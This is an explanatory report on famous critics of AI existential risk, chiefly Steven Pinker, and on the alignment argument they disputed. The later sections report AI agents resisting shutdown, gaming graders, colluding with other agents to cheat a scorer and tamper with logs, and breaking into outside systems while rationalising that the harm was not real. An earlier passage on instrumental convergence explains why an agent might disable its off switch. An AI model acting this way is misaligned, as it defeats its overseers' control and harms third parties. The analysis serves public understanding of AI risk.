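# Famous public intellectuals who dismissed existential risk from AI

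## The argument these critics rejected, and who they are

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI systems will cause human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Philosophers and computer scientists developed much of the argument for this risk in the 2000s and early 2010s, for a small readership. In 2014 Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk brought the warning to a mass audience, and other famous people answered that the fear was misplaced. These critics included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the philosophers John Searle and Daniel Dennett, the economist Tyler Cowen and the science fiction writer Ted Chiang.

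These critics rejected different parts of the argument. Some doubted that machines could become intelligent enough to matter, others doubted that an intelligent machine would want anything, and others thought the prediction of catastrophe was too vague to act on. Judging any of these objections requires knowing which part of the argument it disputes.

### The argument in five steps

AI safety proponents argue that the risk is serious and deserves work now. Most versions of their argument share five steps.

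1. Capability. AI systems come to outperform people at the tasks that confer control, such as research, engineering, strategy and persuasion.
2. Goals. Training does not reliably give these systems the goals their makers intended.
3. Instrumental reasons. Most goals give a system reasons to gain resources and avoid shutdown.
4. Failed correction. People do not notice the problem, or do not fix it, in time.
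5. Stakes. The result is human extinction or a permanent loss of control.

Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers or users intend, and misalignment is the failure to do so. The whole chain of reasoning is therefore called the "alignment argument".

Discussion of step 1 is usually about superintelligence, an AI system that far outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks that matter. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom counted scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills among those tasks. He excluded Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion, because it was good only at chess. One proposed route to superintelligence is an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI systems faster and faster. The mathematician I. J. Good described it in 1965, in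 a passage that the neuroscientist Christof Koch quotes in *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* (Scientific American). Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that surpassed people at all such tasks could design a better machine.

Step 1 doesn't require an intelligence explosion, or even full superintelligence. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report he wrote at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, assumes only systems that make and carry out plans, understand what power would do for those plans, and outperform the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power. He puts less weight than earlier writers on a sudden leap in ability. Refuting the runaway feedback loop therefore refutes one version of step 1, but not Carlsmith's.

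A common reply to step 2 is that a truly intelligent machine would know better than to do something monstrous. AI safety proponents answer with the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal (something an agent wants for its own sake). Bostrom (2012) gave the thesis its standard form in *The Superintelligent Will*. He defined intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. Under this definition, the thesis can be true even if there are objective moral truths, because a system could be a superb planner and lack whatever faculty would make it grasp those truths or care about them. Carlsmith gives the example of an AI programmed to lose at chess. Making it smarter would make it better at losing, but would not make it see that it ought to win.

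The orthogonality thesis is weaker than it sounds, though, because it concerns only what is possible. Intelligence and decent goals might still tend to go together in practice, a point Carlsmith says he first heard from the philosopher David Chalmers. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, the philosopher Stuart Armstrong defends a narrower version, that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist, both in theory and as physical machines. Even that does not establish step 2, which is about what training produces. Step 2 rests on how machine learning works. Developers search for a system that scores well on some measure of behaviour, and they do not directly control or understand the goals behind the score. The orthogonality thesis removes one reason to expect those goals to turn out well anyway.

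The paperclip maximiser is the best-known illustration of this argument. In a 2003 paper, Bostrom imagined a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It resists any attempt to change that goal, and converts the Earth, then growing portions of space, into paperclip factories. Bostrom used the example to show that artificial minds need not have humanlike motives, and that a well-meaning team could cause a disaster by making a mistake in designing the goal system. He chose paperclips as an arbitrary goal, not as a prediction, and in the same passage he found it just as conceivable that a superintelligence would want only to serve humanity. Neither the designers nor the machine in the story bears anyone malice, which is easy to miss in retellings, including Pinker's later use of the story against the people who tell it.

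Giving an AI a modest goal, such as making exactly 32 paperclips, would not necessarily limit the resources it uses, as Bostrom argued in 2012. After making the 32, the machine could use spare resources to check its count repeatedly, since every check makes success slightly more certain. It would have no reason to stop if using those resources didn't set back any of its goals and it had no better use for its time.

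That is a small example of instrumental convergence, the claim behind step 3 that agents with very different goals have the same reasons to gain resources and to keep anyone from switching them off. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to improve themselves, protect their goals from modification, protect themselves from harm and acquire resources. He called these tendencies drives, meaning that they will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them. Bostrom kept the idea and gave a reason for each tendency. A machine cannot work towards its goal if it no longer exists, and it will stop working towards that goal if someone rewrites it. Energy, matter and computing power help with nearly any goal.

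Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. He pointed out that most people fill out their tax returns without any drive to do so, because failing to would get in the way of other things they want. The reasons in step 3 are of the same kind and don't involve a lust for power or a fear of death. He also attached conditions. The argument for self-preservation applies to an agent whose goal reaches some way into the future. An agent among rivals of similar strength may lose more than it gains by grabbing resources. An agent may even change its own final goals on purpose, for instance to make its promises credible to others. His thesis therefore covers "many intelligent agents", and he did not claim that it let anyone predict what a particular one would do.

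Steps 1 to 3 describe a dangerous machine, and people manage dangerous machines all the time. Step 4 is the claim that this experience may not carry over. Carlsmith observes that nuclear contamination is hard to clean up but is not trying to spread. A power-seeking system would work against the people trying to contain it, and it might behave well in tests because good behaviour leads to deployment. He does not take such deception for granted, because it is a fairly specific behaviour, developers will be watching for it, and he expects a good number of smaller failures to serve as warnings. Much of his pessimism is about how people will behave, with less careful developers going ahead and others following so as not to fall behind.

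Step 5 covers both extinction and outcomes in which humans survive but permanently lose any say in what happens to them. Carlsmith allows that humanity may one day rightly decide to share power with AI systems. The catastrophe he describes is humanity losing power to them without choosing to.

### A worked example: Carlsmith's 5%

Carlsmith also divided the argument into six premises and gave each a probability that assumes the earlier premises are true. His premises do not line up exactly with the five steps, so the third column below gives the nearest match. The last column shows the overall probability if a critic lowers that row's number to 1% and accepts the other five.

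| Carlsmith's premise, for the period to 2070 | Probability | Step | Total if this factor alone is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable, planning, strategically aware AI becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 1 | 0.08% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 1 | 0.06% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but look attractive to deploy | 40% | 2, 3 | 0.13% |
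| Some deployed systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 3, 4 | 0.08% |
| Their power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 4, 5 | 0.13% |
| This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5 | 0.05% |

Multiplying the probabilities of the six premises gives 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051, or about 5%. A critic who cuts one of them to 1% lowers the total to between 0.05% (1 in 1,850) and 0.13% (1 in 780), depending on which one. Halving any one of them lowers it only to 2.6%, or 1 in 39. A critic would have to halve all six to bring the total down to 0.08%, roughly the result of cutting just one to 1%.

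So a sound objection can change rather little. If a critic persuaded Carlsmith that step 3 is half as likely as he thought, the remaining risk would still be far above what anyone tolerates from an airliner. To dismiss the risk altogether, a critic needs a reason to think that some step is close to impossible, or a reason that makes several steps less likely. One candidate for the second kind is that machines never act on goals of their own, which would lower several of the six factors.

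The total would fall a little less than the table suggests, because Carlsmith regards his figure as a lower bound. Catastrophe could happen even if one of the six premises were false, for example if somebody built such a system out of scientific curiosity rather than because of a strong incentive. He also asks readers to treat the numbers as very tentative. His result ranged from about 1% to about 40% when he used low-end and high-end guesses for each premise, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

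The method is also disputed, because people hesitate to assign very high probabilities, so a longer chain of premises tends to yield a lower total. Carlsmith tried to check for this by redoing the calculation with three premises (65%, 35% and 20%) and again got about 5%, though he admitted that he was by then used to thinking in terms of the original six. The forecaster Eli Lifland, in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, had a more basic objection to the report's framing. He thought that focusing on how catastrophe might come about, rather than on how humanity gets to a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely, pulled estimates down. Estimates could also be biased upward, since the people Carlsmith discussed these questions with most were, as he noted, heavily selected for being worried about them.

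Carlsmith's own estimate has gone up. In May 2022 he added a note putting it above 10%, so halving one factor still leaves at least the 5% he began with. In a November 2025 post, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he wrote that the technology AI companies are building has a "double-digit" probability of destroying the entire future of the human species. That figure isn't directly comparable to his earlier ones, because it has no 2070 deadline and doesn't come from the six-part calculation. He added that a year spent working out the most promising plan for safe superintelligence had made him more pessimistic. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is one of the companies he had in mind. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay he wrote after joining Anthropic, he still treats loss of control as a realistic prospect and wants societies to be able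 to slow AI development if safety requires it.

### The warnings the skeptics were answering

Very little of this reasoning had reached the general public in 2014, but Hawking's warning had. The BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* reported that the physicist had told an interviewer that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". He expected such a system to redesign itself at an ever increasing rate, and thought people could not compete because biological evolution is slow. Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, had called AI "our biggest existential threat" that October. In January 2015 Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, told Reddit users that he shared the concern about superintelligence and did not understand why some people were not worried. Of the five steps, Hawking's remarks cover step 1, in its intelligence-explosion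 form, and step 5. They omit the reasons for expecting a more capable machine to be hostile or indifferent to people, which make up most of the argument.

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published the best-known later warning, a single sentence of 22 words that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern machine learning, signed it, as did Gates and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Governments noticed such warnings. *The Problem*, a long statement of the case for extinction risk, mentions a bipartisan forum in the US Senate with "doomsday scenarios" in its title. The center's sentence contained no argument, and Cowen was among those who attacked it. The philosopher Leonard Dung, in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment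 through AI*, grants that warnings of this kind typically came without systematic arguments, and he offers a four-premise argument to fill the gap. This partly excuses the skeptics. A reply to Hawking's interview may be fair and still not address steps 2 to 4, because Hawking never mentioned them.

### The outside skeptics

An outside skeptic is a critic of AI existential risk whose fame comes from work outside AI research. The first of them spoke up within months of the early warnings. Searle published an essay in The New York Review of Books in October 2014. Utopia or Dystopia's *Is AI a Myth* (2014) describes him as the most famous skeptic from the previous peak of interest in AI, in the early 1980s. The following month, the technologist Jaron Lanier (2014) began his talk *The Myth Of AI* with news reports about Musk and Hawking. The talk appeared on Edge, a website where prominent scientists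 and writers debate one another. Its listed commenters included Pinker, the science writer Michael Shermer and Kevin Kelly of Wired magazine.

Edge then put its annual question for 2015, "What do you think about machines that think?", to a much larger group. The prompt included Hawking's sentence, and nearly 200 public intellectuals answered, according to MIRI's *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI* (2015). (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that has long argued that the risk is serious.) Pinker (2015) stated his thesis in his title, *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*. Dennett suggested that the singularity, the supposed moment when humans lose control of machine intelligence, might be an urban legend, according to the publisher's summary in The Kurzweil Library's *What to Think About Machines That Think*. Shermer took up Pinker's reasoning in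 a 2017 piece that Edge excerpted. Kelly and Chiang published their best-known objections the same year, and Cowen joined the argument in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT.

| Name | Source of fame | Main objection | Published by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searle | Philosophy of mind; the "Chinese room" thought experiment | Computers have no beliefs, desires or motives, so they cannot be out to get anyone | 2014 |
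| Lanier | Virtual reality; books on digital culture | AI is a myth that hides the people whose work makes the software function | 2014 |
| Pinker | Psychology of language; bestsellers on human nature and progress | Takeover fears project a human appetite for dominance onto intelligence | 2015 |
| Dennett | Philosophy of mind and of evolution | Runaway AI is a distraction from nearer dangers, later including "counterfeit people" | 2015 |
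| Shermer | Founder of Skeptic magazine | Doom scenarios rest on a false analogy with natural intelligence | 2017 |
| Kelly | Founding executive editor of Wired | Intelligence has no single scale and is not limitless | 2017 |
| Chiang | Science fiction, including the story behind the film *Arrival* | Superintelligence is capitalism's picture of itself | 2017 |
| Cowen | Economics; the blog Marginal Revolution | Proponents have arguments but no tested model | 2023 |

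This report covers critics who became famous outside AI because that fame accounts for their influence. Many people who will never read a paper on alignment have read Pinker, and they trust him because of work that has no bearing on whether step 2 is true. This doesn't count against the critics in particular, since Hawking, Musk and Gates, who took the risk seriously, were not AI researchers either. Outside fame also doesn't determine which side a person takes. Koch, the neuroscientist, found some of Bostrom's assumptions absurd but still concluded that his basic theory deserved to be taken seriously.

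The line between outsiders and AI experts is not sharp. Searle and Dennett had argued about machine minds for decades. Lanier is a computer scientist. He was chief scientist of a company that Google bought for its pattern-recognition work, and he has been at Microsoft since 2006. He counts as an outsider because the public knows him for pioneering virtual reality and criticizing social media, which is how UnHerd introduces him.

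Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell are AI researchers, but they make some of the same objections as these critics, to the same audiences. LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for his work on neural networks, and Mitchell studies AI at the Santa Fe Institute. The objections Carlsmith set out to address include Pinker's and those in "Don't Fear the Terminator", an essay LeCun wrote with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador for Scientific American. In 2023 LeCun and Mitchell argued the skeptical side together at the Munk Debate in Toronto.

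## Pinker's argument that AI doom projects male dominance onto machines

Steven Pinker argued against fears of an AI takeover in his answer to Edge's 2015 question, in the "Existential Threats" chapter of *Enlightenment Now* (2018), and in an essay for the collection *Possible Minds* (2019). His core argument in all three was that intelligence and the wish to dominate go together in humans, particularly men, and that people who fear a takeover wrongly assume they go together everywhere.

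### The argument from 2015 to 2019

Pinker started from the computational theory of mind, the view that thinking is a kind of computation. On this view beliefs are a form of information, while motivation is a form of feedback and control, like a thermostat correcting the temperature of a room. They are different parts of a mind, so a builder could supply one without the other. The rest of the argument goes like this:

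- Intelligence is the ability to find new ways of attaining a goal.
- The goal itself comes from somewhere else. A system can be very good at getting things without wanting anything in particular.
- In human beings, natural selection supplied many of the goals. Selection is competitive, and it gave some primates a wish to beat their rivals and pile up resources.
- Engineers design machines. Machines have not spent millions of years competing to reproduce, so nothing has put that wish into them.
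- Anyone who expects a superintelligent machine to want to rule is therefore projecting a trait of one species onto intelligence in general.

In the 2015 version, Pinker called the trait a "parochial alpha-male psychology" and traced it to brain circuits that respond to testosterone. He offered women as a counterexample and found it telling that technological prophets rarely imagined AI developing "along female lines", fully able to solve problems but with no desire to kill innocent people or dominate civilization.

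Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*, which Pinker adapted from the 2018 chapter, contains neither the phrase nor the example. Instead he used the shmoos, comic-strip creatures who apply their considerable ingenuity to barbecuing themselves for hungry humans. He also pointed out that jet planes have surpassed eagles at flying, but nobody expects them to swoop down and seize cattle. The bigger change was that he added a second target, the story of a machine that follows its instructions too literally. He thought the evil-robot story had become too kitschy to take seriously and that the people issuing warnings had moved on to this one.

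The 2019 essay, *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, repeats both arguments nearly word for word. What it adds is a theory of why intelligent people make the mistake. Pinker thought that prophets of technological disaster treat technology as the force that drives history, and so underrate the norms, laws and institutions that societies use to control their machines. (In both later versions he also argued that intelligence is a collection of special-purpose mechanisms, which is an objection to step 1.)

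The projection argument is a good reply to one kind of warning. Some people reason that because humans domesticated or exterminated less intelligent animals, a more intelligent machine will do the same to humans. The same inference appears in many films. It generalizes from a single species, and Pinker is right that human motives explain part of what humans did.

Pinker's example of women shows only that a capable mind can lack the wish to dominate. Bostrom had already granted this in 2003, when he allowed that a superintelligence might want only to serve humanity. A woman with no wish to rule anybody still locks her door, saves money and tries to stay alive, because nearly everything else she wants depends on her being safe and having resources.

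### The premise he shares with Bostrom

Pinker's separation of goals from intelligence is close to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. Bostrom used the idea against people who assume that a very intelligent machine would be kind, while Pinker used it against people who assume that it would be cruel. Both uses are legitimate, but they leave open the important question of what determines a machine's goals if intelligence doesn't.

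Pinker answers that the designers set a system's goals. His reassurance therefore depends much more on step 2, whether designers can give a system the goals they intend, than on claims about testosterone.

The word "designed" is the weakest part of the argument, because developers build a modern AI system by adjusting the numbers in a neural network until it scores well, not by writing goals into it. In *Enlightenment Wars*, a January 2019 reply to his critics, Pinker explained how such networks learn and acknowledged that people often can't reconstruct how one reached its decision. He took this as a sign that the method had reached its limits. He expected that better AI would have to represent human ideas and goals more explicitly, and that this would make it easier to control.

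That forecast was wrong, because the technology arrived without the transparency he thought it would need. The strongest systems of 2026 are still neural networks, far larger than the ones he described, and their developers still can't determine the systems' goals from the numbers inside them.

Pinker's defenders can fairly point out that training differs from natural selection. A language model has no mates to win or offspring to feed, so there is no obvious pressure towards dominance for its own sake. But training does favour behaviours that score well, and whether that produces anything dangerous depends on what a system can do to raise its score.

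### Why step 3 needs no lust for power

In 2015 Pinker responded to the idea that an AI system might deliberately disable its safeguards by asking, "Why would it want to?" Another contributor to Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015) argued that only things that want to stay alive have self-interest, and that computers don't mind being switched off.

Instrumental convergence, the claim behind step 3, is an answer to both of them. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who later debated Pinker, explained it using the example of a robot that fetches coffee. The numbers here are invented for illustration.

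Suppose a robot's only goal is to deliver one cup of coffee. Somebody might switch it off on the way, so it has a 90% chance of succeeding if its off switch works. If it disables the switch first, its chance is 99%. A robot that picks whichever action is more likely to deliver the coffee will disable the switch, even if it has no aversion to being off and no desire to be in charge.

Pinker would object that no competent engineer gives a robot only one goal. Suppose, then, that the robot earns 1 point for delivering a cup and loses points for disabling the switch. On average, it scores 0.90 if it leaves the switch alone and 0.99 minus the penalty if it disables it, so any penalty above 0.09 keeps the switch working. The kind of design Pinker had in mind succeeds in this case.

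If the robot has 100 cups to deliver, with the same odds for each, disabling the switch once protects every delivery and raises the expected total from 90 cups to 99. The penalty for disabling it must now exceed 9, so 0.09 is far too small. The more a system can gain by disabling a safeguard, the larger the penalty must be, and this applies to every safeguard, including any that the designers never thought to protect. Developers of a trained system also can't write the penalty in directly. They can only reward behaviour that looks as though the penalty were there.

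The example itself assumes that the robot knows about the switch, can reach it, and chooses its actions by comparing their likely results. Real systems do these things imperfectly, if at all.

In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a more general version. They studied an agent that moves among a finite number of situations. A reward function gives each situation's value, and an optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that collects as much reward as possible over time. They defined a situation's power, roughly, as the reward an optimal agent could expect from there, averaged over many reward functions. A situation therefore has more power if it leaves the agent better placed to achieve whatever it happens to want.

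Their main results concern choices between two options, where one leaves the agent with equivalents of everything the other would, plus more. For most reward functions, an optimal agent takes the option that leaves more open. "Most" is measured by shuffling any given reward function's rewards among the situations in every possible way and counting how many of the shuffled versions favour that option.

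For example, an agent might have a choice between accepting shutdown, which leads to one final outcome, and staying on, which lets it choose among three others. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to the four outcomes, and shutdown gets the highest reward in 6 of them. An agent that cares only about the final outcome therefore prefers to stay on in the other 18, or three quarters of the cases. If staying on offered 99 outcomes instead of three, the agent would prefer it in 99 cases out of 100.

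The proof does not require evolution, rivals or a desire for power, so it answers Pinker's claim that only a history like ours could give a system reasons to seek power. But it does not predict what a given AI system will do. The theorem is about optimal policies, and training produces systems that are not optimal and may not be maximizing any reward. It also counts every shuffled reward function equally, although developers choose theirs carefully and most of the possible ones are unlike any that a developer would use. Turner and his colleagues said they had not proved that superintelligent AI would seek power. Much of what they count as power, such as staying switched on, can also be harmless.

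### The misreading argument

Pinker's second target was stories like the paperclip maximiser, in which a machine told to maintain the water level behind a dam floods a town, or one told to make people happy puts everyone on a dopamine drip. In the Popular Science adaptation, he called these scenarios self-refuting because each needs two assumptions that he found absurd. The first is that people would be gifted enough to design an all-powerful AI, yet foolish enough to give it control of the universe without testing it. The second is that the AI would be brilliant enough to rewire brains, yet too stupid to understand its instructions. He wrote that engineers could not forget to install the ability to balance conflicting goals or to grasp what a speaker intends, because those abilities are part of intelligence.

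Pinker has turned out to be largely right about machines grasping what a speaker intends. Current language models usually understand ordinary instructions in context, and literal-mindedness now looks like an unlikely cause of catastrophe. Some older illustrations of AI risk depended on it, including one in which a machine that has learned about happiness from pictures of smiling faces fills the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces.

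But a system can understand an instruction without being motivated to follow it. A good tax adviser knows what the legislature was trying to achieve and uses that knowledge to get around it. Bostrom's paperclip machine could know that people don't want to become paperclips and act no differently, because none of its goals depends on what people want. Similarly, a system can only balance conflicting goals that it already has, so if human safety isn't one of them, getting better at balancing won't add it.

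This reply relies on Pinker's own premise that intelligence and motivation are different. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson noticed the conflict soon after the book came out. In *Review of Steven Pinker's Enlightenment Now* (2018), he asked why, if the two are completely separate, somebody couldn't end up with vast intelligence serving a goal that looks insane to us. People have often used great intelligence for base or bizarre ends. Aaronson admired the book and did not campaign about AI risk, which he thought was much less imminent than several other threats.

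Pinker's later statements make the conflict worse. In *Enlightenment Wars* he wrote that AI "won't be truly intelligent" unless people can engineer it to respect their goals and correct its mistakes. ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?* quotes him calling a system that pursued paperclips and ignored everything else "artificially stupid". If he defines intelligence that way, he can't also say that goals are extraneous to it. And a system that plans better than any human is no safer because it falls outside his definition.

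Pinker's case is stronger on the assumption about people. In 2015 he compared AI safeguards with the common sense that goes into food processors and table saws, and expected progress to be slow enough for engineers to learn at every stage. In the 2019 essay he reported that death rates from industrial, domestic and transport accidents had fallen by more than 95% since their peaks in the first half of the twentieth century, because governments and engineers studied accident statistics and changed regulations and designs. He found it bizarre to suppose that the same societies would hand control of the physical world to untested machines.

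This is an objection to step 4, failed correction, and it deserves more attention than the line about alpha males. Its main weakness is that engineers made cars safer by studying a very large number of crashes, and nobody would be left to study an extinction. Learning from accidents can still work if smaller failures come first and people act on them, as Carlsmith thinks they may. Another weakness is that a table saw behaves the same way whether or not an inspector is watching, which may not be true of a system that can recognize a test.

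Pinker's advice on the extreme case, a malevolent, tamper-proof "Doomsday Computer", was simply not to build one. Aaronson replied that people had built nuclear weapons for reasons that seemed morally impeccable at the time, and that a dangerous AI would spread more easily because anyone with the code could copy it.

### Torres's charge about the quotations

The most detailed criticism of the 2018 chapter was about its scholarship. Phil Torres, a writer on existential risk who now publishes as Émile P. Torres, went through part of it sentence by sentence. Torres accused Pinker of taking quotations out of context, relying on magazine articles where scholarly work existed, and attacking views that nobody in the field held.

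The best-documented example concerns Eric Zencey, a political economist. Pinker took a quotation from an article in the magazine *Reason* in which Zencey said there is "seduction in apocalyptic thinking", because it gives a person's life historical meaning. Torres wrote to Zencey and published his answer in *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker’s Chapter “Existential Threats”*. Zencey said the quotation was accurate but "taken completely out of context", and complained that too many people used it to suggest that he doubted the danger of an ecological apocalypse.

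Pinker replied in an email that he allowed a colleague to publish. He said that he had also corresponded with Zencey, who stood by the remark but added that the appeal of apocalyptic thinking doesn't make it wrong. Pinker maintained that he had quoted an apt phrase and had not claimed that Zencey agreed with him. On AI, he complained that Torres appealed to authority and offered no defence against the chapter's arguments. He wrote that nobody would ever build a machine with the single goal of making paperclips, since even his Cuisinart has a safety guard. He also suggested that Torres was attacking the book because it threatened Torres's career.

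The two sides hardly disagree about the facts. Zencey wrote the words and meant them, but he also expected serious ecological trouble, which a reader of the chapter would not guess. The complaint about context is fair, but it doesn't affect whether machines will seek power.

Torres's point about the Y2K bug matters more, because Pinker used Y2K as his model for the AI scare. Many older programs stored years as two digits, and in the 1990s experts warned that they would fail when 1999 became 2000. The world spent about $100 billion on preparations, and very little went wrong. In a version of the chapter for the Globe and Mail, Pinker concluded that the Y2K threat had barely been real, since many countries and small businesses that did nothing had no problems either, and he put annihilation by AI in the same class.

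Pinker's source for the Y2K story was a short New York Times article with a video, both of which Torres checked. The article concluded that much of the alarm was overblown but that some concerns had been legitimate. The video cited a US Senate report which found that government and industry had averted a crisis, though they may have overspent by 30%. If the Senate was right, people fixed a technical fault in time because others had raised the alarm, which is roughly what AI safety proponents hope for. However, some places did nothing and came to no harm, which is still evidence for Pinker's view. Pinker didn't discuss Y2K in his email replying to a shorter article by Torres in Salon.

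### What trained systems have done

Pinker observed in 2018 that no AI program had made a move towards taking over the lab. The programs he had in mind captioned photographs and played games. Developers have since built agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, so researchers can now look for the tendencies he attributed to evolution.

An early test resembled the coffee example. In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, reported that OpenAI's model o3 sometimes sabotaged a script that was about to shut it down while it still had maths problems to solve. In some runs it did so despite being told to allow the shutdown. Researchers at Google DeepMind later found that, in their tests, the behaviour disappeared once the instructions made clear that shutdown took priority over the task. They attributed it to confusion about priorities, though others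 had interpreted it as self-preservation.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a July 2026 study by Højmark and colleagues from the safety lab Apollo Research and OpenAI, tests the effects of training more directly. The researchers took versions of o3 from successive stages of a single run of reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a higher score from a grader. They taught each version that its grader rewarded one behaviour and that its users or developers wanted another, then observed which it chose. Later versions chose the behaviour they had been taught the grader rewarded more often than earlier versions did.

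The misreading argument does not account for this gap between understanding and motivation. The models had learned what their users or developers wanted, but more training made them less inclined to do it. The run included no safety training, so the result shows how reinforcement learning can affect a model without such training, not how released products behave. Wanting a grader's approval is also very different from wanting to rule, although a capable system might learn to manipulate a grader.

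Soon afterwards the public learned that many agents had tried to do just that. In July 2026 agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated with Redwood Research, a safety lab. Ryan Greenblatt (2026) summarized their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents, each in its own closed-off environment, had communicated on an unauthorized message board. Within four hours they had a way to cheat on the whole test. They then worked together for days to make the scoring software accept the cheating, and tried to tamper with logs.

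The investigators found few signs of alpha-male psychology. The agents mostly tried to fool an automated scorer and rarely seemed concerned with hiding from people. Some risked their own results to help other agents. At least one decided the activity was malicious and stayed out of it.

The inquiry was small. According to beSpacific's copy of the report (2026), three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and looked mostly at a single week of activity. They couldn't run experiments on the model most involved because OpenAI had restricted access to it.

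In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its own Claude models had broken into real outside systems, also during hacking tests. The models' instructions said that they had no internet access, but a setup error had given them access. Anthropic identified two problems, recklessness (a willingness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task) and biased reasoning (a tendency to explain away evidence that the surroundings were real).

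The most serious case involved a model called Claude Mythos 5. When a step in its plan required a payment, it looked for money. It wrote repeatedly in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic replayed the episode with clearer signs that its surroundings were real, the model admitted that real harm was more likely but carried on much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another model stopped as soon as it realized that its target was real, though in most replays it kept going.

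A skeptic can find plenty of support for Pinker in these incidents. Anthropic reports that none of the Claude models pursued a goal beyond the exercise, coordinated with other agents or tried to escape oversight. The exercises asked for hacking, and the models ran without the safeguards that protect released products. Proper isolation from the internet would have prevented all four incidents. The company then added new tests, stronger monitoring and tighter isolation, as Pinker says engineers do. In a simulated version of the problem, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. On this reading, the agents were careless tools in badly run tests, and there is no evidence of a machine that wants to be in charge.

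AI safety proponents can accept nearly all of that and still say it supports step 3. They claimed that an ordinary goal, rather than a desire to be in charge, would give the machine reasons to get around barriers, acquire resources and interfere with whoever or whatever was checking its work. In this case, agents whose goal was to pass a test did all three.

Pinker asked in 2015 why a system would want to disable its safeguards, and the proponents' reading fits the evidence on that question better, because an assigned task was reason enough. The incidents don't establish that more capable systems would carry the same behaviour to the point of catastrophe. That depends largely on whether people can correct the behaviour, and the evidence on correction is mixed. The drop from 80% to 30% is the kind of progress Pinker predicted, but Anthropic's testing before release gave no warning of misalignment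 this severe. The company also searched its training for the source of the biased reasoning and found no single cause. Training did not seem to reward the habit directly, since the habit became no more common as training went on.

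## Pinker's exchanges with Stuart Russell and Scott Alexander

Pinker has debated several people who take existential risk from AI seriously, and two of these debates covered most of the alignment argument. In 2020 he recorded a podcast with Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard university textbook on AI and had recently published *Human Compatible*, a book about keeping AI under human control. In autumn 2026 he exchanged public letters with Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten.

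### Where Pinker and Russell agreed

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risk, published the 2020 conversation as *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations, Benefits, and Possible Existential Threat of AI*. It lasted nearly two hours and turned to existential risk after about 70 minutes.

By then the two agreed on a lot. Both held that intelligence does not determine goals. Pinker traced the idea to the philosopher David Hume, who called reason the slave of the passions. Pinker later called the orthogonality thesis a "fancy-schmancy" way of referring to it. Both also thought that the neural networks of 2020 were close to their limits. Russell was reasonably confident that superintelligence would arrive by the end of the century, which was later than most AI researchers expected. He said he just smiled when people proposed to get there by making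 existing systems a thousand times larger. Both men misjudged the technology, since larger networks kept improving. But their disagreement about risk didn't depend on that forecast, because Russell wasn't claiming that the danger was near.

Pinker also made a point about morality, which Russell did not challenge. He said that reason alone supplies no moral goals, but that an agent that wants to persuade others, or depends on how they treat it, can't insist that only its own interests count. It has to offer reasons that apply to everybody, which pushes it towards something like the Golden Rule. Step 2 would be less of a worry if the same were true of AI, but this pressure comes from needing other people's cooperation, and the alignment argument is about systems that might stop needing it. A system could also learn to argue in terms of fairness while giving other people's interests no weight.

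### The phone and the bee

Pinker divided the scenarios of catastrophe into those in which a machine wants power and those in which it does damage as a side effect of pursuing something else. He answered the first kind with his argument about dominance and natural selection. Russell replied that the machine with a will to dominate was a straw man, and that he knew of no serious thinker in the field who believed in one.

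Pinker had also called fallacious the better version of the argument, that a system needs to survive in order to reach whatever goal it has. He said that his iPhone does nothing to stop him dropping it into a toilet, and that a honeybee dies when it stings because evolution has programmed it to protect the colony rather than itself. Some readers who commented on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, a later discussion on the Alignment Forum, were saddened that Pinker had argued about AI for years without showing familiarity with instrumental convergence. This criticism was unfair, because he knew the argument about survival and had an answer to it, though a poor one.

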